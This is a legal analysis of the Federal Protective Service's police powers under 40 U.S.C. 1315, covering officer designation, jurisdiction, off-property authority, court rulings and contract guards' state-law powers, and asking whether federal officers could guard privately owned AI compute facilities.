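# Federal Protective Service authority and whether it can reach privately owned compute facilities

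## The Federal Protective Service and the buildings it guards

The Federal Protective Service (FPS) is a police and security force within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It protects several thousand civilian federal buildings and the people in them. These buildings include Social Security offices, taxpayer assistance centers and immigration offices, and the government rents many of them from private landlords. FPS gets its powers from one section of the U.S. Code, *Law enforcement authority of Secretary of Homeland Security* (40 U.S.C. 1315, "section 1315"). AI companies keep some of their most valuable assets in privately owned data centers protected by company guards. Section 1315 does not mention data centers, so whether federal police could guard them under current law depends on the section's general wording about property and officers, and on what kind of force FPS is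 in practice.

### Who guards compute facilities now

A compute facility is a data center that trains or runs advanced AI models. It contains thousands of servers and the systems that keep them running, such as cooling, fire suppression and door controls. An attacker who gains control of those systems could shut down the servers without touching them. The facility also holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Guards therefore must prevent both sabotage and theft, but a guard at the gate cannot stop theft over the network.

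As of late April 2026, data center owners largely set their own security requirements and chose their own physical protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). They buy much of that protection from outside firms. One of these, Salute, serves 80 percent of data center operators worldwide and offers security staff and equipment from the first day of construction. Fences and cameras are standard, and some sites have added robot dogs. Companies that share a building also share responsibility for its security, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a failure.

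Interest in stronger security for data centers has grown quickly. Drones hit Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, and Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. Some former officials and people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that data centers should perhaps have security closer to that of nuclear plants. The federal response at that point was limited and did not include stationing federal officers at data centers. The FBI had stepped up its contacts with owners and operators, but a government shutdown had halted a study by DHS's cybersecurity agency of how data center failures might spread to hospitals and other sectors. The Trump administration had not signaled any new security requirements for data centers.

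### Officers, guards and money

FPS is small for the number of buildings it covers, and its officer count seems to be falling. In January 2025, DHS's *Protection of Federal Property* (2025) put the force at nearly 900 law enforcement officers, protecting over 8,500 properties and the roughly 1.4 million people who work in or visit them. That proposal led to the department's current rules of conduct on federal property (6 CFR part 139, or Part 139), in force since 5 November 2025. By October 2025 the count was 776, including 497 inspectors, the officers who patrol and respond to calls, according to *Declaration of Robert Cantu* (2025). Cantu, deputy director of the FPS region covering Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, made the declaration under oath to a federal court. He put the number of facilities at about 8,000, or about sixteen per inspector. The two officer counts may use different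 definitions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Most of the people a visitor meets at the door are contract guards rather than FPS officers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 13,000 contract guards in *Federal Protective Service* (2025), or about seventeen for every officer, using Cantu's figure. An FPS officer is a DHS employee whom the Secretary of Homeland Security has designated under section 1315(b)(1), and who may carry a firearm and make arrests under federal law. A contract guard, officially called a Protective Security Officer (PSO), works for a private company under contract to FPS and has no police powers under the statute.

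FPS usually staffs an entrance by hiring a security company. If it took over a data center, the change could amount to replacing one firm's guards with another's, with federal officers on call. GAO found contract guards at only roughly 2,500 of the about 9,000 facilities FPS protects.

Most of FPS's budget pays for guards and security equipment. For fiscal year 2027, the House Appropriations Committee recommended $2,026,455,000 for FPS in *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the same as in 2026, all of it covered by fees from the agencies FPS protects. The White House budget chapter *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) divides that sum into $481 million for FPS's own operations and $1,545 million for countermeasures, which include the guards and equipment. DHS's *Homeland Security Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview* lists the equivalent of 1,550 full-time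 FPS staff and requests 15 more, so by Cantu's count only about half the employees are officers. The committee also set aside $3.8 million for FPS's work at major national events and for equipment against drones.

Much of an officer's work is inspection and advice. FPS inspectors assess each building's weaknesses and recommend fixes to its Facility Security Committee, which represents all the federal tenants. A December 2024 law requires the committee to respond within 90 days and to justify accepting the risk if it rejects a recommendation, but FPS cannot overrule it. The rest of the work is policing. According to DHS, officers responded to 17,168 incidents in fiscal year 2022, about two per property, and made 505 arrests.

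The FPS response to protests at a single immigration building in Portland, Oregon, gives some idea of how well a force of this size could guard a site that never closes. Cantu told the court that FPS has the resources to patrol and answer calls during the workday, and that keeping officers at the Portland building day and night from June 2025 had cost more than two million dollars in overtime and expenses. He first said that 115 officers had gone there from other regions. In his *Amended declaration of Robert Cantu* (2025), he lowered the number deployed to about 86, roughly 65 of them inspectors, but still said that FPS could not sustain the deployment. The government filed both statements to defend sending the National Guard to Portland, so it had a strong reason to emphasize the strain. Even so, 86 officers is a ninth of the whole force, and they were sent to protect one building. A compute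 facility would not normally face nightly crowds, but it does run all night, and there are many such facilities.

### From special police to Homeland Security

FPS grew out of a corps of building guards. In June 1948 Congress allowed the head of the Federal Works Agency, a New Deal body that looked after government buildings, to appoint uniformed guards as special police with the powers of sheriffs and constables on the property. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes their original mandate as narrow, limited to enforcing federal law and posted rules on federal property. In 1949 Congress abolished the agency and passed its functions to the General Services Administration (GSA), which still owns or leases most civilian federal office space. In 1961 the force gained plainclothes officers, who could investigate and make warrantless felony arrests for offenses on the property.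 The GSA Administrator established FPS by administrative order in January 1971, giving the force its present name.

Until 2002, the uniformed force could protect only buildings that the federal government owned or occupied and that GSA controlled, unless another agency in control of government property asked for help. The Homeland Security Act of 2002, passed after the September 11 attacks, moved FPS to the new DHS and rewrote section 1315. The new text dropped the requirement of GSA control. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a duty to protect property "owned, occupied, or secured" by the federal government, and it allowed officers to work outside that property to the extent needed to protect it. The main legal problem, which exists only because of the 2002 text, is whether any part of that language can cover a private data center.

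The 2002 rewrite gives the powers to the Secretary, who delegates them, mainly to FPS. DHS lists other possible recipients, including the police at the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Mount Weather site. The Secretary may also assign the protection of a specific building to another federal agency.

FPS has moved twice within DHS. It was first part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and *The Federal Protective Service and Contract Security Guards* (Reese, 2008) reports that it had over 15,000 contract guards there. In 2009 the Secretary transferred it to the directorate that Congress later renamed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA works with private owners of critical infrastructure, including data centers, so for about a decade FPS was in the same part of DHS as the office concerned with private infrastructure. In 2019, according to GAO, DHS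 chose to place FPS in the Management Directorate under the Under Secretary for Management, where it remains. In April 2026 the administration proposed merging that directorate into the Secretary's own office, and in June the House Appropriations Committee told DHS to keep the existing structure.

### Whose criminal law applies

When an FPS officer catches someone in the act, the available charges depend partly on the land's legislative jurisdiction. This is the division of power between the United States and a state to make criminal law for that land. DHS describes three kinds of legislative jurisdiction and the charges available under each.

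| Jurisdiction | Whose criminal law applies | Federal territorial offenses | State crimes borrowed as federal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Federal law only | Yes | Yes |
| Concurrent | Federal and state law, and either government may prosecute | Yes | Yes |
| Proprietary | Mainly state law, plus federal laws of general application and agency regulations | No | No |

Many federal crimes apply everywhere in the country, including damaging government property (18 U.S.C. 1361) and assaulting a federal officer (18 U.S.C. 111, the charge that followed several of the Portland arrests). FPS officers can enforce these laws on all three kinds of land. They can also cite people for breaking the rules of conduct on federal property, and violations carry up to 30 days in jail.

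Territorial offenses, by contrast, apply only within the special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States, where Congress acts more or less as the local legislature. Ordinary assault between private people is one such offense. If one visitor punches another in the lobby of a federal office, it is a federal assault only if the building is on exclusive or concurrent land. On proprietary land, state law governs the assault, although the officer might still write a citation for causing a disturbance.

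Even where Congress acts as the local legislature, it has never written a complete criminal code. The Assimilative Crimes Act (18 U.S.C. 13) fills the gaps with the surrounding state's criminal law. It applies when the United States has exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction over the land, no federal law covers the conduct, and a state law does. The usual example is a drunk driver in a parking lot on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction, whom prosecutors charge with a federal offense based on the state's drunk-driving law.

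The Act does not cover proprietary land because state criminal law already applies there. The state never gave up jurisdiction over the land, so its own police and prosecutors can enforce its criminal code. The United States is in roughly the same position as any other owner or tenant, except that it can also enforce the federal laws that apply everywhere.

Proprietary land is also the norm. According to DHS, fewer than 10 percent of GSA facilities are under known exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction. That figure counts only known cases, and a site's status can depend on old records, but a private compute facility would very probably be on proprietary land. The United States gets exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction only where a state has given up or shared its own, which does not happen just because a company builds a data center or an agency rents space in one.

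Even if FPS could lawfully protect a privately owned compute facility, federal charges would cover some crimes there but not others. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime anywhere, which probably covers the theft of secret model weights. Smashing a company-owned server is not damage to government property, and a fight between two contractors in the loading dock would be a matter for state law.

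Section 1315(e) allows the Secretary to make agreements with state and local governments so that FPS officers can enforce state and local law alongside the local police. The agreements must serve the protection of property that the federal government owns or occupies, so they expand the laws FPS can enforce but not the buildings it can protect. They also require the state or local government's consent. In Portland, by Cantu's account, the city police told FPS that they would come only for "life/safety" situations and for nothing related to immigration. A compute facility on proprietary land would likewise depend on its local police for most ordinary crime, regardless of who guarded it.

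## The police powers in section 1315 and where officers may use them

Section 1315(b)(2) lists six things an FPS officer may do "while engaged in the performance of official duties". Five are ordinary police powers: enforcing federal law, carrying firearms, making arrests, serving warrants and investigating offenses. The sixth is the other-activities clause, which lets officers carry out other homeland security activities that the Secretary prescribes. Officers could use most of the five police powers in the lobby of a data center just as they could in the lobby of a Social Security office. The main legal limit is on where DHS may send officers and for what purpose.

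### The five powers

Under (b)(2)(A), officers may enforce federal laws and regulations "for the protection of persons and property". Because the clause refers to "property" rather than "federal property", on its face it covers laws that protect private people and private property. In its 2025 rulemaking, DHS read the clause broadly, stating that FPS may enforce all federal laws and regulations, subject to the limits of legislative jurisdiction.

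Officers may carry firearms under (b)(2)(B), but the rules on when they may fire them come from the Constitution and DHS policy, not from section 1315. Under the department-wide use-of-force policy, as DHS revised it in February 2023, an officer may use deadly force only when necessary, meaning that the officer reasonably believes the person poses an imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury to the officer or someone else. At a compute facility, an officer could therefore shoot an intruder who was about to kill a technician, but not one who was only walking out with a drive of model weights, however valuable the weights were.

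The arrest power in (b)(2)(C) is the broadest of the five. An officer may arrest someone without a warrant for any federal offense committed in the officer's presence. The officer may also do so for a federal felony committed out of the officer's sight, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed it or is committing it. Neither rule mentions federal property. Suppose an officer outside a federal office sees two men loading servers into a van at the data center across the street, and has reasonable grounds to believe they are stealing trade secrets. That is a federal felony, so the wording of (C) allows the arrest even though the government owns neither the building nor the servers. If the men had only smashed a window, (C) would not allow the arrest, because that is normally a state crime and not a federal one.

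DHS describes its practice more narrowly, saying that FPS makes arrests off federal property for federal offenses against that property or the people on it. That description would not cover the men with the van.

Officers may serve federal warrants and subpoenas under (b)(2)(D). Under (b)(2)(E), they may conduct investigations "on and off the property in question", at any distance, but only into offenses that may have been committed against federally owned or occupied property or people on it. An FPS investigator could therefore serve a subpoena on a data center for the records of a customer who had threatened a Social Security clerk. Theft of the data center's own model weights would fall outside (E) and would normally be a case for the FBI.

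Only the words "official duties" tie the arrest power to federal property. The Secretary designates officers under (b)(1) "for duty in connection with the protection of property owned or occupied" by the government. Guarding the federal office is such a duty, and the officer in the example makes the arrest across the street while performing it. If DHS had posted the same officer at the data center to prevent thefts there, the posting would need a basis in the statute other than the arrest power. The federal crime of assaulting an officer covers officers who are performing official duties, so a person who fought off an arrest at the data center could argue in court that the officer was not performing any.

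Before 2002 Congress put the property limit into the powers themselves. The U.S. Code preserves the older text, and the differences are large.

| | Uniformed special police (1948 powers) | Plainclothes special police (1961 powers) | Designated officers (since the 2002 rewrite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the powers apply | On federal property under the agency's control | On federal property under the agency's control | Wherever the officer is performing official duties |
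| Arrest without a warrant | As a sheriff or constable, on the property | Felonies on the property, on reasonable grounds | Any federal offense in the officer's presence, and any federal felony on reasonable grounds |
| Firearms | No mention | On federal property and while traveling | No limit of place |
| Investigation | No mention | By officials who already had investigative functions | Offenses against federal property or people on it, wherever the evidence is |

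The 1948 officers had the powers of a sheriff, including the power to break up fights and unlawful assemblies, but only within the property line. Someone throwing bricks from the far sidewalk was mostly a matter for the city police. The 2002 text removed that limit from the list of powers and replaced it with a test based on the officer's duties, which is harder to apply because it sets no fixed boundary.

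### Designation

Only people designated by the Secretary have these powers, and under (b)(1) the Secretary may designate only DHS employees. That excludes company guards, city police and FBI agents, whatever other powers they may have.

The Brennan Center's *Inside the Federal Protective Service, Homeland Security’s Domestic Police Force* (2024) counts about 92,000 law enforcement officers across DHS, in agencies such as Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE and the Secret Service. That is about a hundred times the size of FPS. The Secretary can lend any of them to FPS by designating them under section 1315, which DHS calls cross-designation. The shortage of FPS officers is therefore a weaker obstacle to guarding compute facilities than FPS's own size suggests, provided that the Secretary is willing to take people off the border or out of airports.

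In June and July 2020, the FPS director tried to cross-designate officers from CBP, ICE, the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service by signing memoranda intended to give them section 1315 powers. Some of these officers went to Portland, Oregon, where DHS was policing racial justice protests around federal buildings. That November, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FPS Did Not Properly Designate DHS Employees Deployed to Protect Federal Properties* (2020) concluded that the memoranda had designated nobody. The director had written "I designate you" and referred to an attached distribution list, but there was no list, and he had not sent the memoranda to any particular officers.

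The inspector general reasoned that "designate" ordinarily means to set someone apart for a duty, which an order addressed to no one in particular cannot do. According to FPS's own training slides, only officers named on a master list held the powers. The document that authorized the director to designate officers from other agencies also barred him from delegating that authority, so a trainer could not make the designations by later compiling a list of attendees.

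DHS disagreed. FPS told the inspector general that no statute or policy prescribed how to carry out a cross-designation. It said it had everything it needed, namely the authority to designate, the consent of the other agencies' heads, and officers who had taken its training and met the Attorney General's guidelines. The department's Office of the General Counsel added that section 1315 does not require designation by name, and that FPS kept a list of everyone who had completed its five-step process. FPS said it had trained more than 5,700 officers. The inspector general accepted that DHS could design its own process but said the director's memoranda did not describe one.

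The inspector general seems to have the better argument about the 2020 paperwork, since it is hard to say whom the director chose if he did not have their names. But the inspector general's opinion does not bind a court, and part of it depends on a ban on redelegation that DHS had imposed on itself and could lift. The problem is also easy to fix. In October 2020 FPS began giving trainees individual letters signed by the director, although the general counsel's office still maintained that nothing had been wrong.

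According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, officers without a valid designation did not have the specific powers in section 1315 and had to rely on whatever powers their home agencies' laws gave them. FPS could not confirm that several of the officers in Portland had taken its training on section 1315, and some of those officers used force there.

The powers that the memoranda were supposed to confer also covered only law enforcement on the federal property that FPS assigned. The Secretary can evidently give a borrowed officer less than the full statutory authority. If DHS sent borrowed officers to a compute facility, a lawyer would want to read the officers' letters as well as the statute.

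### Guidelines and state agreements

Under subsection (f), officers must use their powers in accordance with guidelines that both the Secretary and the Attorney General have approved, so DHS cannot set the rules alone. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the guidelines restrain officers. The Brennan Center found that the public version of the guidelines for cross-designated officers mostly restates the statute and basic criminal law.

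Agreements with state and local governments under subsection (e) can save a good deal of time by letting FPS officers bring state charges directly, even on proprietary land. Without an agreement, an officer who sees a purely state crime has to call the local police, wait for someone to arrive and ask that person to bring charges. DHS gives this as one reason it wanted federal rules that apply off the property.

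Agreements under subsection (e) can give FPS officers state-law powers, but they must serve the protection of federal property. A willing governor therefore could not use one simply to place a data center under FPS authority, though the subsection's heading, "Authority outside Federal property", may suggest otherwise. An officer with state-law powers could arrest someone for a burglary next door to a federal office if the burglar was on the way to that office, but the agreement would not make FPS responsible for policing burglaries at the neighboring property.

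### How far officers may go from the property

Officers' duties under (b)(1) extend beyond federal property, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect it and the people on it. This off-property authority has no set distance limit, but officers' actions must serve that protection and go no further than it requires.

When DHS proposed Part 139 in January 2025, it said that off-property enforcement requires a nexus, or connection, between what the officer does and an offense directed at the federal property or people on it, such as firing a weapon at a federal building from elsewhere. In its view, officers have more freedom to investigate, and may look into a threat against a government employee wherever it was made.

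This reading is sensible and fairly narrow. An officer has a reason to leave the federal property only after someone has done something to it or to the people in it.

DHS officers had authority beyond GSA property, but until late 2025 they relied on GSA's rules of conduct, which applied only in or on that property. In 1998 a federal court in Colorado held that one of those rules did not apply to a man who had sent threatening faxes to the government from his home. DHS gave the example of two people throwing bricks at a federal building, one standing on the property and the other a foot outside it. An officer could cite only the first under GSA's rules. For the second, the officer had to use the federal crime of damaging government property, or state law. DHS also described crowds who had stood on the city street beside a federal building, blocked access to it and laid down boards with nails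 sticking out.

DHS closed the gap with Part 139, which it adopted in June 2025 without substantive changes. It had received one public submission, which it considered out of scope. The rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but DHS moved the date up to 5 November 2025 (Department of Homeland Security, 2025). It skipped the usual notice and comment, saying that violence against federal officers and buildings made the change urgent. GSA removed its older rules on 20 January 2026, explaining in the Federal Register's *Federal Management Regulation; Conduct on Federal Property* that they now duplicated those of DHS.

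The new rules do not all apply equally outside federal property. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct on Federal Property* (2025) applies Part 139 to areas outside federal property to the same "extent necessary" as the statute. Fourteen kinds of conduct are offenses even outside the property if they affect, threaten or endanger it or the people on it. They include disorderly conduct, obstruction, flying a drone so as to cause damage, and tampering with a computer network or industrial control system without authorization. The tampering rule would be useful for protecting a compute facility that was federal property, because an attacker could break it from another city. The maximum penalty would be only 30 days in jail, but a prosecutor would probably bring a more serious federal charge.

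By contrast, the duties to obey the directions of security staff and to submit to a search at the entrance apply to people on federal property. An officer in a neighbor's parking lot can cite someone for throwing a bottle at the federal office, but cannot use Part 139 to search the neighbor's visitors.

DHS defended the wider reach by comparing it to a Forest Service regulation that prohibits conduct that "affects, threatens, or endangers" federal property in that agency's care, including conduct outside the national forest. DHS later used the same three verbs in its own regulation. According to DHS, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the Forest Service regulation in *United States v. Parker* (2014) as within the agency's power to make rules for protecting that property.

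The analogy supports the rules about bricks and bottles. If the Forest Service may punish a person who damages the forest from outside, DHS may plausibly punish one who damages an office from outside, although DHS acts under a different statute, which a court could read more strictly. In both cases the harm has to fall on federal property, so *Parker* does not support an agency acting on private land to protect the landowner.

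Critics worry most about the verb "affects". The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law pointed out in *New DHS Rules Affecting Protests Near Federal Property* (2025) that people inside a federal building can hear a loud protest on a public sidewalk, so the ban on loud or unusual noise might now apply to the protest. The worry seems justified, because a noise can affect a building without making it necessary to protect the building. The rules repeat the statute's necessity test where they define their scope, so a court could dismiss citations that fail the test, but only after an officer had issued them.

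### The general counsel's memo

In October 2025 DHS went further when its acting general counsel, Joseph Mazzara, sent a memo to all FPS staff. The memo leaked, and the only public passages are those in *DHS top lawyer says 'no legal barrier' to actions officers can take*, a report by the independent newsletter The Handbasket. Mazzara wrote that concerns about section 1315 stopping officers from acting beyond the property were "misplaced", and that the only limits off the property were the Constitution and necessity.

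His main example was a sniper in a private home several blocks from a federal building. He wrote that officers who had identified the sniper could enter the home to eliminate the threat. He also wrote that officers could leave federal property to arrest a person who had thrown a rock at them from across the street, and could put up fences and barriers nearby to control people and vehicles.

The sniper is an easy case. A sniper had in fact opened fire on an ICE office in Dallas the month before, killing two detainees. On any reading of the statute, stopping the shooter is necessary to protect the people in the building, and the Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant to enter a home but makes an exception for such emergencies. The rock thrower is only slightly harder. Both cases fit the reading DHS had given in the rulemaking, because someone has committed an offense against the federal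 property or its occupants and the officers are responding to it.

The fence, by contrast, restricts everyone who uses the street, most of whom have done nothing, and it stays up between offenses. To cover it, Mazzara needed a looser test, so he wrote that there is no legal barrier where "a reasonable nexus to protecting that property exists". A nexus to protection in general is much easier to show than the nexus to an offense described in the rulemaking. But Congress wrote "necessary", and many measures have a reasonable connection to protecting a building without being necessary for it.

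In the email that accompanied the memo, Benjamine Huffman, the senior official in charge of DHS's Management Directorate, went further still and wrote that the guidance applied to FPS officers and "by extension" to any DHS personnel protecting ICE or CBP facilities. But section 1315 gives off-property authority only to officers whom the Secretary has designated. If a 2020 memorandum designated nobody because it had no list of names, the 2025 email to all staff probably designated nobody either. ICE and CBP officers would need to rely on any other powers they may have under immigration law.

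A year before the memo, the Brennan Center criticized section 1315 for not specifying how far from federal property FPS may work or what off-site work is "necessary". It also found that an FPS directive on these duties gave officials little guidance on where to stop. Its evidence is mostly about surveillance. In 2006 FPS compiled a calendar of 75 protests, 60 of which had nothing to do with federal property. In 2022 an FPS agent joined Texas police at the home of a woman who had posted online that people should burn down every government building, and FPS sent her a letter warning of criminal charges. The calendar is very hard to justify under a power to investigate offenses that may already have taken place. The Texas visit is easier to justify because a threat can be an offense, but the post named no building.

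These cases show that FPS has operated well beyond its buildings under administrations of both parties, but not that it had the legal authority to do so. Anyone hoping to use off-property authority for compute facilities would need a court to accept the practice, and little case law supports it.

### What courts have done

The ruling most directly on point, issued in the same month as the memo, concerned a fence in Broadview, Illinois, a suburb of Chicago. On 23 September 2025, federal officials put up an eight-foot fence across Beach Street, which belonged to the village, outside an ICE facility that had drawn regular protests. WTTW News' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Take Down ‘Illegal’ Fence at Broadview Facility* (2025) reported the acting fire chief's complaint that the fence blocked fire engines from businesses further along the street. The village sued.

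DHS relied on its off-property authority. It told the court that protesters had thrown rocks and slashed tires, and that it had a right to protect its buildings "including in areas outside its property if necessary", according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Remove Fence It Built to Block Illinois Protesters* (2025). On 9 October, Judge LaShonda Hunt ordered ICE to remove the fence. She found that DHS and ICE had likely exceeded their authority under both section 1315 and the immigration statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Village of Broadview v. US Department of Homeland Security*.

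The lack of an end date counted against the government. Hunt noted that it had no plan to take the fence down and that its operations in the area had no end in sight (quoted at length in Miller, 2025, *Feds lose yet another case*). She also wrote that nothing in the immigration statute allowed ICE to take over municipal property indefinitely without local consent. She was writing about ICE's powers, not those in section 1315, but the reasoning carries over fairly naturally, because a measure that is necessary during a riot becomes harder to call necessary as the months go by.

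*Broadview* has limited weight as precedent. Hunt decided only that the village was likely to win, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges. The government did not oppose keeping the order in place through the spring of 2026, and in June the two sides agreed to dismiss the case, so there was no final judgment or appeal. DHS never conceded the point, and CBS News reported that it blamed the removal of the fence on "an activist judge". Still, Hunt was ruling on an actual off-property measure taken in response to real violence, and she found that section 1315 probably did not authorize a fence across the street.

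The Portland cases are less direct. In *Index Newspapers v. U.S. Marshals* (2020), journalists and legal observers had sued over their treatment at the 2020 protests. The Ninth Circuit refused, over one dissent, to suspend an order protecting them while the government appealed. It recounted the trial judge's point that general police power belongs to the states, so local officials may order a crowd off the public streets. The federal agencies had not claimed that power. Their silence is weak authority, but it fits a narrow reading of section 1315, under which federal officers outside their buildings may deal with people who attack the buildings, while the city handles other policing of the street.

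In a later Portland case, five people brought constitutional claims in November 2025 over the treatment of demonstrators outside the city's ICE building, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Dickinson v. Trump*. Judge Michael Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon granted preliminary relief in his *Order of Preliminary Injunction*. Such claims can stop officers from mistreating people wherever the officers are, but they don't settle whether section 1315 allowed the officers to be there.

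### The data center next door

In a hypothetical case, a Social Security office shares a wall with a privately owned compute facility. FPS protects the office but has no responsibility for the compute facility. A man fires at the office from the sidewalk, then runs into the compute facility.

FPS officers may follow him into the data center and arrest him there. He has committed a federal felony in front of them, he is still a danger to people in the office, and the Constitution allows officers in hot pursuit of a dangerous suspect to enter a building without a warrant. They may return later with a subpoena for the data center's camera footage, because the offense was against federal property and (b)(2)(E) lets them investigate it anywhere.

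Suppose the company then asks the officers to stay. Its consent would solve one problem, since the officers would no longer be on someone else's land against the owner's wishes, as the fence in Broadview was. But a landowner cannot give a federal agency powers that Congress has withheld. The officers would still need a duty under section 1315, and with the gunman in jail it is hard to see what they would be protecting the office from.

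The best argument for a permanent post is that some dangers are permanent. The data center's roof may overlook the office's entrance, or the data center may be an attractive target for a truck bomb that would also bring down the office. DHS could reasonably say it needs an officer next door for as long as the danger lasts, and section 1315 sets no time limit. A court might well accept the rooftop post, particularly if the owner agreed to it. It might even accept a checkpoint for trucks.

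But the officers would be there to protect the Social Security office. They could stop the truck bomb, but they would have no reason to check a departing engineer's bag for model weights, because the theft would not harm the office. A compute facility mainly needs its guards to control who enters the server halls and what leaves them, and off-property authority does not cover that. Opening a small federal office next door for this purpose would not help either, because the officers' duty would still be to protect that office.

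If DHS posted officers inside the data center with the owner's consent, it is not obvious who would go to court to remove them. Broadview was defending its street, but a company that had asked for federal police would have no complaint. The legality of the arrangement might go untested until the officers arrested someone, such as a suspected thief, who could be the first to challenge their authority to be there.

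## What contract guards may and may not do

Contract guards can carry guns and sometimes detain people, but their right to do so comes mainly from state law rather than section 1315. If a data center guard's employer switched from a contract with the owner to one with FPS, the guard's legal powers would barely change.

### Why the Secretary cannot designate a guard

Under section 1315(b)(1), the Secretary may designate only "employees of the Department of Homeland Security." Contract guards are employed by security companies, so the Secretary cannot designate them, even if FPS has trained them.

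Contract guards are probably not DHS employees, although a lawyer could argue that they are in substance, because FPS sets their training requirements and inspects their posts. The usual legal definition of a federal employee, in 5 U.S.C. 2105, requires a federal official to have appointed the person to the civil service, and no one appoints contract guards. Section 1315 does not refer to that definition, but a court would likely start with it. DHS could avoid the problem by hiring the guards itself and then designating them, but this would make the federal payroll much larger.

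### What the federal rules let guards do

In Part 139, DHS lists a contract guard's tasks as screening the people, belongings and vehicles that enter federal property, confronting people suspected of breaking building rules, and reporting to FPS. The list is open-ended but does not include arrest.

Most of the working rules in Part 139 refer to "security personnel", which includes FPS officers, contract guards, court security officers and armed guards from other parts of DHS who do similar work. Security personnel inspect people and vehicles for weapons and explosives. They may turn away or remove anyone who does not comply with screening, and they may stop a vehicle that breaks traffic rules. A visitor who ignores a guard's lawful order commits a federal offense, but the guard has to call an officer to write the citation.

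DHS's rules also allow security personnel to "take other appropriate law enforcement action" against a person who fails to comply with security procedures. Because guards are security personnel, a guard might read this as permission to make an arrest. The better reading is that it lets each of them take only the actions that their own legal authority makes appropriate. DHS issued the rules under section 1315 and cannot use them to give guards powers that the statute reserves for designated employees.

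FPS appears to read the rules the same way. Its officials told GAO that guards may seize illegal items and detain visitors who refuse to take prohibited items off the property, but that FPS personnel decide whether to issue a citation or make an arrest.

These rules don't cover the most important search at a compute facility, which is checking bags on the way out for drives containing model weights. They direct security personnel to look for firearms, explosives, dangerous weapons and their parts. Another rule bans removing federal property without authority, but the drives would normally belong to the company. Guards would need another basis for these searches, such as a condition in the company's employment contracts.

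### Where the gun and the power to detain come from

An armed guard needs whatever license the state requires for armed security work and must also meet FPS's own conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that these included a background investigation, basic and refresher training from the contractor, CPR certification and a written examination that FPS administered.

Federal law generally bans guns in federal buildings (18 U.S.C. 930). An exception for officers performing official duties covers FPS officers. Contract guards most naturally fit a different exception, for people carrying a gun lawfully and for a lawful purpose, so their right to be armed in the building depends largely on state law.

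State law governs when a contract guard may use force or detain someone. A guard may use force under the state's rules on self-defense and the defense of others, which apply to any private person. The power to detain comes from the state's law on private arrest, often called citizen's arrest, unless the state gives licensed guards broader authority.

Guards must also follow the FPS contract and their post orders, the written instructions for each guard position. These can add restrictions beyond state law, such as a ban on leaving the entrance to chase someone, but they cannot authorize anything state law forbids.

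### A gunman at the checkpoint

At a federal office on proprietary land, state law determines what a contract guard may do if, for example, a man at the lobby checkpoint points a pistol at the people in line. The rules differ somewhat between New York and Texas.

| | Guard in New York | Guard in Texas | FPS officer in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the gunman as he is about to fire | Yes, unless the guard knows that retreating would keep everyone completely safe | Yes, with no duty to retreat | Yes, with no duty to retreat |
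| Hold him after he drops the gun | Yes, for an offense he actually committed in front of the guard | Yes, for a felony or an offense against the public peace committed in the guard's view | Yes, for any federal offense committed in the officer's presence |
| Hold a man whom a witness accuses of shooting a federal employee outside | Only if he actually committed a felony | Not under the private-arrest law, because the guard did not see it | Yes, on reasonable grounds to believe that he committed a federal felony |

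All three may shoot when the danger is greatest. New York's duty to retreat, in section 35.15 of its Penal Law, rarely matters in a crowded lobby, because a guard who retreats leaves the visitors in danger. It could matter more if the guard were alone, but New York makes an exception for someone stopping a burglary of an occupied building, which might cover a guard who shoots a gunman forcing his way past the checkpoint.

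The larger difference is in arrests based on someone else's word. If a witness points out a man as an offender, a guard in Texas has to call the police and let the man leave unless he threatens someone, because Article 14.01 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure allows a private person to arrest only for offenses committed in that person's presence or view. A guard in New York may hold the man, but if the witness picked the wrong person, the arrest was unlawful and the guard could face a lawsuit. An FPS officer may arrest him on reasonable grounds, and the arrest is lawful even if the witness turns out to be wrong.

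The officer is also better protected than a guard from state prosecution. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *In re Neagle* (1890), states generally cannot prosecute a federal officer for an act that federal law authorized and that the officer reasonably thought necessary. A guard could try the same defense, but would have to identify a federal law that authorized the act, and section 1315 does not mention guards.

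A Texas guard may sometimes have more freedom to use deadly force than an FPS officer. Sections 9.42 and 9.43 of the Texas Penal Code sometimes allow deadly force to stop a thief who is escaping at night with someone else's property, if the owner has asked for protection and the guard reasonably believes there is no other way to recover it. As written, this could cover a thief running from a Texas data center at night with a drive of model weights. DHS policy would not let an FPS officer shoot that thief unless the thief also posed an imminent danger to someone. FPS could impose the same limit on its guards by contract, so guards brought in under federal protection might have less freedom to shoot than the guards they replaced.

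### The inspector general's finding

If the gunman gets past the checkpoint and runs upstairs, the guard's orders would usually forbid following him. State law would allow it in New York and Texas, where a private person may defend others, and would let the guard shoot if the gunman was about to kill someone. In October 2024 the DHS inspector general reported that contract guards generally may not leave their posts to respond to an active shooter elsewhere in the building, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says*. The inspector general attributed this partly to differences between state and local laws on self-defense and detention, and concluded that guards "may not be fully prepared or have ample authority to respond" to physical threats.

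The legal part of the finding is right about detention, as the example of the man in the red coat shows. It is less convincing about following a shooter upstairs, because neither state in the example prohibits that. The orders may have more to do with FPS wanting simple instructions that work in every state, or with the risk of leaving the entrance unguarded.

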